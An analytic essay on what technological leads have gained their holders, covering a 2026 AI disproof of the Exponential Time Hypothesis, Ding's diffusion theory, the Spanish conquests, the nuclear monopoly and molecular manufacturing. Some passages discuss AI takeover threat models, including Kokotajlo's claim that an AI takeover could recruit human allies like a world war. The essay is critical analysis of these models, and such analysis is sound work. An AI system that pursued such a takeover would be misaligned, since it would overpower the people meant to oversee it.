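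Even a well-kept secret may gain its owner nothing. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that later protected much of the world's internet traffic. GCHQ kept it secret and made little use of it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same method in 1977, patented it, founded a company based on it and became famous for it.

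Rivals also learn from the first mover's success. Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, only one works, and a laboratory needs a year to try each. The first mover will need three years on average, while a rival that hears which solution worked will need one.

A rival that learns only that the problem can be solved also gains, because it can now justify the expense. If a project costs $100 million, would earn $300 million and has a 20 percent chance of success, the expected return is $60 million and a sensible manager turns it down. Once a competitor has succeeded, the manager might raise the chance to 90 percent and the expected return to $270 million. This news helps much less when the hard part is making the product. Everyone knows that ASML's chip-printing machines work, but no second supplier has emerged.

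### A double discovery in October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition mentions up to three variables. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* sets of answers to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that every algorithm would need at least about 2^(*εn*) steps for some constant *ε* above zero. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on this conjecture.

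OpenAI and Anthropic both proved it false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though extremely slowly, so the exponent eventually falls below *εn* however small *ε* is. An older, weaker conjecture from 1990, which rules out only exponents as small as *n*^(1−*ε*), has not been refuted. Brunner and colleagues showed that many results built on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the 1990 conjecture, with a slight loss.

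OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that a computer check followed the next day. It announced the result on 26 October. A few hours later, Anthropic announced a nearly identical result, which its own model had also reached on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. So both models disproved the 27-year-old hypothesis on the same day, and OpenAI's lead was at most a few hours. Neither company had announced anything by then, so neither could have learned from the other's announcement that the problem was solvable. More likely, two companies with models of similar strength were trying them on the same famous problems.

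Outsiders began building on the published proofs almost at once. By 27 October, one researcher had rebuilt an old result on a weaker assumption. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), published on 30 October, presented improvements to Anthropic's algorithm. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Claude models, which Anthropic sells. Two other people independently worked out similar figures for the same algorithm in the same few days.

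Nobody gained power from the discovery itself, because neither algorithm is usable. By Majdoddin's estimate, Anthropic's version starts to beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. The improved version needs 2^(8.6 billion), a number with about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

By contrast, anyone who discovered a fast, practical method of breaking encryption would have good reason to hide it. But if OpenAI had found such a method on 16 October and kept it secret, Anthropic would also have had it that day.

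The episode is a limited test because it concerned pure mathematics, which anyone can copy from a page. Both companies are also American, so it is weak evidence about the distance between the United States and China. The proofs are public, but the companies kept a lead because the models that found them were internal. Paturi told the news agency AFP, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that releasing a proof does not give others equal access to the tools that produced it. If scientific progress gives anyone a lasting advantage, it will probably come much more from owning a better means of discovery than from any particular result.

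### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Political scientists disagree about how a country gains power from a discovery. The older view, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises above the others by monopolising innovation in leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in early industrial Britain. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising the idea.

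Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology more widely than its rivals do, even if it did not invent the technology. Such technologies raise productivity across most of an economy. Ding rejects the older view that power goes to the inventor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *from laboratory to hegemony*, a review of the book, likens that view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

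| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The country that first dominates a new industry | The country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely |
| Where the gain comes from | Monopoly profits and exports in a few industries | Higher productivity in most industries |
| When it comes | Early, before rivals catch up | Decades after the invention |
| Institutions that help | Elite research, top scientists, close ties to key industries, controls on leaks | Wide engineering training, links between universities and ordinary firms |

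In Ding's version, the delay comes from reorganising everything else around the new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. Owners had built those factories around a central steam engine, and electricity saved them little until they rebuilt.

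That rebuilding needs many competent engineers and relatively few geniuses. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". In the early nineteenth century it meant mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and in the late twentieth it meant computer science degrees.

### Three industrial revolutions and a statistical test

Ding tests both theories on three periods. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss the results in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the October 2025 issue of the journal *Asia Policy*.

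Britain pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution. Ding credits associations that trained mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so that machinery spread through many trades. This is the weakest of his three tests because both theories correctly predict Britain's lead. Britain also dominated cotton textiles, the classic leading sector, and tried to keep its advantage by banning machinery exports.

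The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, separates inventors from adopters more clearly. Ding found that American firms had pioneered less than a third of the major innovations in steel, electrical equipment, chemicals and motor vehicles, although historians often explain America's rise by its dominance in those industries. Germany had the best chemists and the strongest chemical industry, yet the United States became the productivity leader. Ding attributes its lead to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, and to engineers who could apply basic chemical processes in many kinds of factory.

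The count of innovations is good evidence against an American monopoly on innovation, but weaker evidence that invention didn't matter. It gives a minor process the same weight as the motor car, and a country with 30 percent of the entries might still have more than any other.

Japan in the 1980s is the most useful case because leading-sector theory makes the wrong prediction there. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and did very well in semiconductors, so by that theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, as many Americans feared it would. But computers spread further through American offices, shops and banks than through Japanese ones, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. The case also shows that the country that dominates a new industry is not always the one that spreads its technology most widely.

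Three cases are a small sample, and Ding drew his theory from them. He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied these periods for lessons about AI and that the evidence led him away from the standard account. The cases' agreement with his theory is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had made the prediction first.

That is why the book adds a statistical comparison across a much larger set of countries. Ding found that countries with a wider base of software engineering skills adopted computers faster. This supports the argument's link from skills to adoption but doesn't test its link from adoption to power. It also can't rule out that richer or better-governed countries simply do well at both skills and adoption.

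### What the critics got right

Most reviewers in the roundtable accept that earlier writers paid too much attention to invention, but they object to what the theory leaves out.

Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides the present. Ding replies that researchers have ways to estimate this early, such as counting how many classes of patent mention a technology. These counts are only a partial guide, because a technology can appear in many patents and still do little for output.

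Drezner also argues that if a shift of power begins decades before anyone can see it, no government will act in time. Ding answers that leaders can at least learn from the theory what not to do, such as turning away Chinese students who would have become American AI engineers.

Drezner also criticises the book for leaving out politics, and Ding mostly concedes the point. New technology creates losers who resist it, and Ding doesn't explain why some governments overcome that resistance. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may adapt their teaching faster, and that policies to spread technology are hard to pass because their benefits are scattered over many people. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding identifies good skill infrastructure partly by the fact that the technology spread, which risks assuming the conclusion.

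David Kang explains Japan more simply by its size. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match total American output. China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of American output per person.

Ding objects that power depends on efficiency as well as size, which Beckley's measure multiplies together. He notes that in the early 1990s Japan reached 71 percent of American output and about 85 percent of American output per person. China's total output is now about 65 percent of America's, and it is much further behind in efficiency, so he concludes that China has further to go than Japan did.

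Ding's two figures for Japan use different measures. The 71 percent figure for total output uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was extremely strong, while the 85 percent figure for output per person uses purchasing power parity. Japan had a little under half of America's population, so 85 percent of American output per person would have given it only about 40 percent of America's total output. The table lists the two measures separately, with the United States at 1.

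| Country and measure | Total output | Output per person | Beckley's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, mid-1990s, market rates | 0.71 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| Japan, mid-1990s, purchasing power parity | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| China, 2025, market rates | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| China, 2025, purchasing power parity | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Purchasing power parity is a better guide here than market exchange rates, because a strong currency does not make factories or offices more productive. At market rates, Japan had already caught up with the United States and China is far behind, but at purchasing power parity Japan never came close and China has passed Japan's best score. Kang's objection is therefore sounder than Ding allows, and Japan's challenge failed partly because of population as well as slow computerisation.

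### American and Chinese AI

The two theories lead to different advice about AI. If leading sectors decide which country gains power, the United States should protect its lead in the best models and keep them from leaking. If Ding is right, a lead in models matters less than how many firms use good models, and a country some months behind can still win. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to do this. China scores well on publications, patents and research spending, but when Ding was writing, it lagged in software engineering skills and in the use of digital tools by ordinary firms.

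Figures on adoption partly support him. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with about 16 percent of working-age Chinese. China's official internet registry, CNNIC, put the Chinese figure much higher, at 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 43 percent of the population. Microsoft probably sees less of what people do on Chinese services, and CNNIC counts occasional users. These figures are a year old, and CNNIC's count had more than doubled in the year to December 2025.

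Counting users is a poor test of Ding's theory because some uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, add nothing to national productivity. The relevant measure is use by firms. About 18 percent of American firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, according to the US Census Bureau. China may be ahead in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000. The Chinese government also seems to have accepted Ding's point about adoption, since it set a target in August 2025 for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027.

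High adoption does not make a small country powerful. The United Arab Emirates came first on Microsoft's list of adoption rates, at 64 percent, and the United States came 24th. Wei and Solingen argue more generally that the countries best at spreading technology do not always dominate.

A simple calculation shows how a country that adopts AI faster could overtake the one that invented it. Suppose two large countries, an inventor and an adopter, start with equal output. The inventor begins using AI in year 0 and extends it to another 3 percent of its economy each year. The adopter starts two years later but spreads it twice as fast. Both use AI in the same share of their economies by year 4, and by year 10 the share is 30 percent for the inventor and 48 percent for the adopter. If AI raises output by half wherever firms use it, the inventor's output has grown by 15 percent and the adopter's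 by 24 percent, so the adopter is about 8 percent ahead. If both had spread it at 3 percent a year, the inventor would have been less than 3 percent ahead in year 10.

Faster adoption outweighs the inventor's head start, as Ding would expect, but an 8 percent lead doesn't let one great power dominate another. Even if AI multiplied output tenfold wherever firms used it, the adopter's economy would be only 1.4 times as large as the inventor's in year 10. Ding's theory may well explain which of two great powers edges ahead over a generation, but it gives little reason to expect that either will be able to dictate to the other.

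The calculation, like Ding's theory, assumes that people do the work of spreading the technology. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is an exception, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. An AI able to rewrite a company's software and redesign its procedures would supply the engineering skills whose shortage slowed the spread of earlier technologies. The country that invented the most capable AI could then also adopt it fastest, and a broad base of human engineers would matter less. AI that does AI research could also lengthen the inventor's lead. Firms would still have to trust the AI and regulators would still have to allow it, so widespread adoption might take years rather than decades.

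## What past technological leads gained their holders

Nobody yet knows what the first owner of general AI or molecular manufacturing would do with it. The closest evidence is what earlier first movers gained from their leads, and writers on AI often cite it. These cases can be compared by how long the lead lasted, how the holder lost it, what the holder gained, and what stopped it from gaining more.

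The measured length of a lead depends on whether it ends when a rival builds its first copy or years later, when the rival has enough copies to matter. The gain should include only what the holder would not have got without the lead, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing the holder with a similar actor who had the same technology and did worse helps to estimate the gain.

### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

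Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed and captured the emperor Atahualpa, who had some 40,000 troops nearby, and took the city of Cuzco a year later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses these conquests in an essay for the research group AI Impacts to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its enemies'. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. The states he took them from also had gunpowder and sometimes had more cannon than he did.

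Spain's lead in steel, horses and guns lasted for decades, though the Incas began to adapt within a few years. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and besieged Cuzco. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and some of his men fought with captured horses and weapons. But the Spanish held the capital and had many Inca allies, and they finally subdued the whole region in 1572.

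Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says historians attribute the conquests to a combination of causes, including Spanish boldness, firepower, horses and divisions within the two empires. Disease was also a cause, but the death toll alone doesn't show how much it mattered. If 500 Spaniards faced an empire of five million, they were outnumbered 10,000 to 1, and an epidemic that killed nine people in ten would still have left them outnumbered 1,000 to 1.

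But epidemics also kill rulers. In Peru, smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and the civil war over the succession was just ending when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox came with a second Spanish force in 1520, after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor within months and spread among Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

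Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as arms and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlan. The timing supports a narrower claim, because smallpox arrived only after Cortés had first entered the city. It helped him return, and further epidemics killed most of the native population over the next century, which made Spanish rule much harder to overthrow.

Local allies mattered at least as much. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards, about 1 percent of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The siege was a fairly even war between Mexican peoples, many of whom hated Aztec rule, in which one side also had Spanish guns and 13 boats.

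In KatjaGrace's reading group, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions. That is fair, but it means the precedent shows only that a small lead was enough where the enemy was already divided and the newcomers could recruit one side. It might not be enough against a united opponent.

The conquerors did not keep control of what they won. The Spanish Crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés within a few years, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Kokotajlo describes the expeditions as private groups conquering states, which is right about the fighting, but the Spanish Crown ended up with the land.

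### British textile machinery

Britain tried to preserve a technological lead by law. From 1719 it punished people who recruited skilled British workers for foreign employers, and by 1750 the penalty was £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. Parliament banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774 and extended the ban to drawings and models in 1781. The most valuable machine was Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine he patented in 1769.

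Britain's export and emigration bans did not keep Arkwright's machine in the country for long. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a mill using Arkwright's system near Düsseldorf in about 1783. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789, and was spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain's lead was therefore about 14 years over Germany and 21 over the United States. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time British machine makers wanted foreign customers.

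Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, attributes Britain's failure to keep its machinery monopoly to spies and entrepreneurs who got past the customs officials, and argues that a whole economy leaks more than a single AI project would. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on RAND's model of AI competition, counts this monopoly among history's great technological leads, all of which eroded.

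Both are right about the machines, but Britain took much longer to lose the industry. A rival copied the water frame in 14 years, but no country took Britain's place in the market for more than 160. Britain still supplied more than half of the cotton cloth traded between countries in 1913, and Japan did not overtake it as an exporter until 1933. A foreign mill owner with a copied machine still needed mechanics to repair it, trained workers, merchants and cheap coal or water power.

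Even so, cotton gave Britain little control over other great powers. France and the United States could tax British cloth, or make their own at a higher price. Cotton profits did help pay for British fleets and armies, and the wider industrial lead of the Great Divergence gave Britain power over much weaker states.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German reply

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. She carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier British battleships had four, and her steam turbines made her about three knots faster. The navy built her in 14 months, partly to surprise its rivals. Germany's first comparable battleship, the Nassau, joined its fleet in October 1909, giving Britain a 34-month lead.

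Secrecy could hardly have made that lead much longer. The Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a proposal for a ship like Dreadnought in 1903, and the US Congress had authorised two such ships before Britain laid Dreadnought's keel. If Britain had held back, another navy would have built the first one.

Britain's head start in dreadnought battleships gained it few ships. For more than two years it had only one. When Germany's first, the Nassau, entered service, Britain had four, along with three battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

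The new design also devalued older battleships, and Britain had far more of those than Germany did. Suppose a leader has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20. If the leader builds the first ship of a new type that makes all the old ones worthless, its lead shrinks from 20 ships to one, and it has to win the building race again.

Britain won the naval race with Germany by spending more. During a public panic about German shipbuilding in 1909, the government agreed to order eight large warships in one year. By August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 18. Germany could not keep up at sea because it had to pay for an army that could fight France and Russia. Britain's money and shipyards explain the result much better than its 34-month lead does.

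Britain's larger fleet blockaded Germany during the First World War and kept most of the German navy in port, but it could not defeat the German army. The battleship HMS Dreadnought sank only one enemy vessel, a submarine it rammed in 1915.

In *Soft takeoff*, Kokotajlo lists Dreadnought among ship designs that each made the previous fleet obsolete, meaning that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. This exaggerates Dreadnought's advantage. Six of Germany's older battleships sailed with its fleet at Jutland in 1916, ten years after Dreadnought had supposedly made such ships obsolete.

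### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. Many writers consider the monopoly the closest precedent for general AI, because only one state had a weapon that could destroy a city.

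The United States had few bombs for most of that time. The table uses the official count from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and a higher estimate from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which also covers the Soviet Union. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same higher estimates for 1945 to 1950.

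| Year | American bombs, official count | Total yield (kilotons) | American bombs, higher estimate | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35,250 | 640 | 25 |

The official count is more reliable because it comes from the government's weapon records. FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) also treats the numbers released in 1993 as the official ones for these years. On either count, the United States had fewer than 35 bombs until 1948, and even these were not ready to use. In the spring of 1947, the country probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled.

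Aircraft that could carry the bomb were also scarce, because a B-29 bomber first needed major changes to its bomb bays. According to Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*, only 65 aircraft ever received these changes, and only about half of those were in service in 1948. They had to fly from bases in countries such as Britain to reach most Soviet targets.

American planners knew they had too few atomic bombs. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and preferably 466. The stockpile passed the lower figure only in 1949, the year the American monopoly ended, and the higher one in 1952. Also in 1949, a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect the Soviet Union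 to surrender or its army to stop advancing in Europe.

The shortage was partly a choice. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing*, the country's priority after Japan's surrender was to bring its soldiers home, not to build more bombs. American factories made seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. If they had made bombs at the 1949 rate from the start of 1946, the United States would have had about 370 by the end of 1948. It could not have reached that rate in 1946, because its reactors had problems and it had not yet tested the designs that produced more bombs from the same material. But a government that meant to exploit its monopoly would surely have built more than eleven bombs in two years.

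#### How the monopoly ended

American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In the autumn of 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, gave estimates of 5 to 20 years for a Soviet bomb. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency named mid-1953 as the probable date. The historian Michael Gordin found that people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves, for instance, knew that his organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but not how much was still undiscovered.

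The Soviet Union had several agents inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, also describes wartime cargo that Soviet couriers carried home under diplomatic immunity. An American officer who inspected it recorded finding secret State Department papers and a map marked "Oak Ridge", where the United States enriched uranium.

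Spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb project time, but probably not much. Gordin argues that the physics was the easy part and that uranium and heavy industry determined how fast the project moved. Stalin overcame those obstacles by force, taking factories from central and eastern Europe, sending prospectors across Central Asia for uranium, and putting the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population. The Soviet Union still took four years from Hiroshima to its first test, longer than the three and a half years the Americans had needed without anyone to copy.

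#### Preventive war and the Baruch Plan

Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who advocated attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, or threatening to, before the American nuclear monopoly ended. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the choice in 1947 as either a nuclear strike that would "automatically win" or the whole Cold War. He accepts the strategic logic but rejects the plan on moral grounds.

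The logic was wrong for 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs. If three-quarters of them had reached their targets, they would have hit about ten cities, and the Soviet army would still have been in the middle of Europe, facing very few American troops. A strike would probably have started a long war that the United States had the economy to win, but that would have done enormous harm to Europe. An attack in 1949, when the United States had 170 bombs, would have done far more damage, but Harmon's committee still did not expect it to be enough.

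The other proposal was to trade the monopoly for a permanent system of control. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international agency would have taken charge of uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none could have blocked its own punishment. In return, the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

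Stalin refused the plan because the United States and its friends could outvote him in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. He also had little reason to make concessions to end an American monopoly that would end anyway. Suppose he expected to have a bomb in five years. If he accepted the plan, he would face the monopoly for a year or two while the controls came into force, and then nobody would have a bomb. If he refused, he would face it for five years and then have a bomb of his own. He would prefer to accept only if he feared an American attack in the meantime, and American leaders had said publicly that they would not use the bomb for diplomatic pressure.

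#### Why the monopoly yielded so little

During the American nuclear monopoly, communist governments took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious. He called off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido in August 1945, and his air force did not shoot down the planes that supplied Berlin. But he might have been just as cautious if the United States had had the world's largest economy and no bomb.

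The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that the atomic bomb made American leaders more confident about confronting the Soviet Union. But their confidence did not make the threat of a nuclear attack believable to Stalin. The disputes were mostly about eastern Europe, which mattered far more to him than to American voters, and he could guess that the United States would not start a nuclear war over Polish elections. He could also threaten western Europe with his army.

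A shortage of bombs explains much of American restraint before 1949, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war even as the American arsenal grew. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. By 1955 the United States had 2,422, with about 11,000 times the explosive power of its 1947 stockpile, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 200 and few aircraft that could reach America. The United States probably could have destroyed the Soviet Union as a great power in those years, but its leaders decided that the consequences would be too severe.

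Bostrom puts great weight on that cost, which he divides into moral, economic, political and human parts. He also thinks that state leaders rarely gamble everything for a chance to rule the world, and that the risk of later break-ups discourages groups from seizing power. KatjaGrace makes the related point that even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, any small group of Americans would have found it hard to do so.

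Later disputes suggest that nuclear threats generally work poorly. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected 210 cases in which one state threatened another with force to make it change its behaviour. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without them. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none gave no statistical advantage. In CISAC's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are useful mainly for deterrence and self-defence.

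These percentages rest on few cases. Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, so they must have made about 50 threats, and six more successes would have matched other states' success rate. The data also leave out any country that gave in before being threatened. So the study is good evidence that a monopoly doesn't reliably make other countries obey, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

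### How long technological leads have lasted

The nuclear monopoly was long by the standards of technological leads at the time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important during the Cold War. The last column adds the next country in his list.

| Technology | First developer | Second developer | Lag (months) | Third developer |
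|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
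| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom concludes that the second developer typically lags the first by a few months to a few years. The average lag is 26 months and the median 20, but three of the six lags were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. The lag to the third developer was much longer, from 5 years for the fusion bomb to 42 for human spaceflight.

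Some of these lags depend on what counts as having the technology. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when a Soviet test drew part of its energy from fusion, but the lag of 36 months fits the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb, in November 1955. The lag to the 1953 test was about nine months. For missiles, which country came first also depends on the definition. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about 15 months before the first American flight over the full range, but the United States had missiles ready for use slightly before the Soviet Union did.

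Bostrom's choice of technologies also makes the lags look short, because he includes only races that both superpowers finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union never did. American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China and Russia took more than 30 years to field their own.

Leads lasted even longer in earlier periods. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the method, and Europeans couldn't make porcelain until the eighteenth century. Bostrom uses these cases to show that technology now spreads faster. They also show that the length of a lead is a poor measure of its value. Silk made China richer, but Han emperors sent large amounts of it to the Xiongnu, nomads on their northern border, to buy peace.

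### Where precedents mislead

Victories become famous because they are unusual, so they may not show what a technological lead usually gains. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He says that three great conquests from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquerors had few failures.

Europeans with a technological lead also had quite a few failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led the Spanish force that tried to arrest Cortés in 1520, with about twice as many men as Cortés and the same weapons. In 1528 he marched some 300 men into Florida, where he had no emperor to capture or empire to divide, and four members of his expedition survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed a Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for centuries. Kokotajlo says that Afonso de Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the trade of the Indian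 Ocean by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors.

Estimating how often a technological lead brought conquest requires listing all the attempts before looking at their results. If 30 expeditions set out with similar weapons and 6 conquered a state, the success rate is 20 percent, but a reader who knows only the three most famous conquests would put it at 100 percent. Selective evidence can also make leads seem less useful than they were. The great leads of the past all eroded, but a lead can be useful before it erodes, since Cortés needed only two years to conquer the Aztec Empire.

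Politics can also produce gains that are credited to technology. One test is to ask whether other people with the same equipment would have done as well. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spanish also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned in earlier conquests. He may be right, but he reaches this conclusion by elimination, and many Mexicans' hatred of the Aztecs would also explain much of the Spanish success. The same test applies to failures. The American nuclear monopoly yielded little, partly because the bomb had limited uses and partly because two presidents chose not to use it in ways they could have.

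The last common error is to expect the next technology to work like the previous one. Before 1914, the British and German navies both prepared for a great battle between lines of battleships. German submarines came closer than any other weapon to defeating Britain, sinking more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917 alone.

The atomic bomb is an imperfect precedent for general AI. A bomb doesn't help its owner build the next one, and its owner cannot use it without killing people. Bostrom imagines a lead in AI so large that one country could disarm all the others without hurting anyone, or persuade their people to give up their weapons. Most of what restrained Truman and Eisenhower would then disappear. But the owner of an AI could lose its lead much sooner, because an AI's files are easier to copy than a uranium industry.

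## Nanotechnology: what it would have to do, and where it stands

The people who proposed molecular manufacturing expected that a factory that builds with single molecules could build a second factory, and that those two could build two more. Atomic bombs cannot make more atomic bombs, which is one reason the American stockpile grew so slowly. Nobody has made a molecular factory yet, so we have to consider both how much power it would give if it worked and how close anyone is to having it.

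### Ordinary nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that reviewed the field in about 2015, counts carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes as nanotechnology but not as molecular manufacturing, because none of them lets a user program the production of large objects. In 2015 the US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology but had no focused programme for molecular manufacturing.

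Ordinary nanotechnology is advancing quickly, and AI already runs some of the work. Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures* describes a robot, developed by a team led by Shanxi University, that made about 100 stacks of atom-thin sheets in roughly 200 hours. Of 16 devices the team tested at very low temperatures, nine were superconducting. Laboratories in this field still depend on pure boron nitride crystals from one Japanese institute, which gives Japan a little influence over them. Like a lead in any other advanced material, a lead here can make money and slow a rival, but it doesn't multiply a country's output.

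Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that molecular manufacturing would do much more. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a description of his basic machine, the assembler, as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which bonds them onto a growing structure, following instructions on a tape. Drexler expected assemblers to be fast because some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

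An assembler could build more assemblers, so a few could become a large industry without many workers or conventional factories. Engineers already know the physics that governs the parts, so they could design products before anyone could make them. A state might spend years designing aircraft, missiles and sensors on computers, and have the plans ready when its first assembler worked. Drexler concluded that it could then create a "decisive military force" with unprecedented speed.

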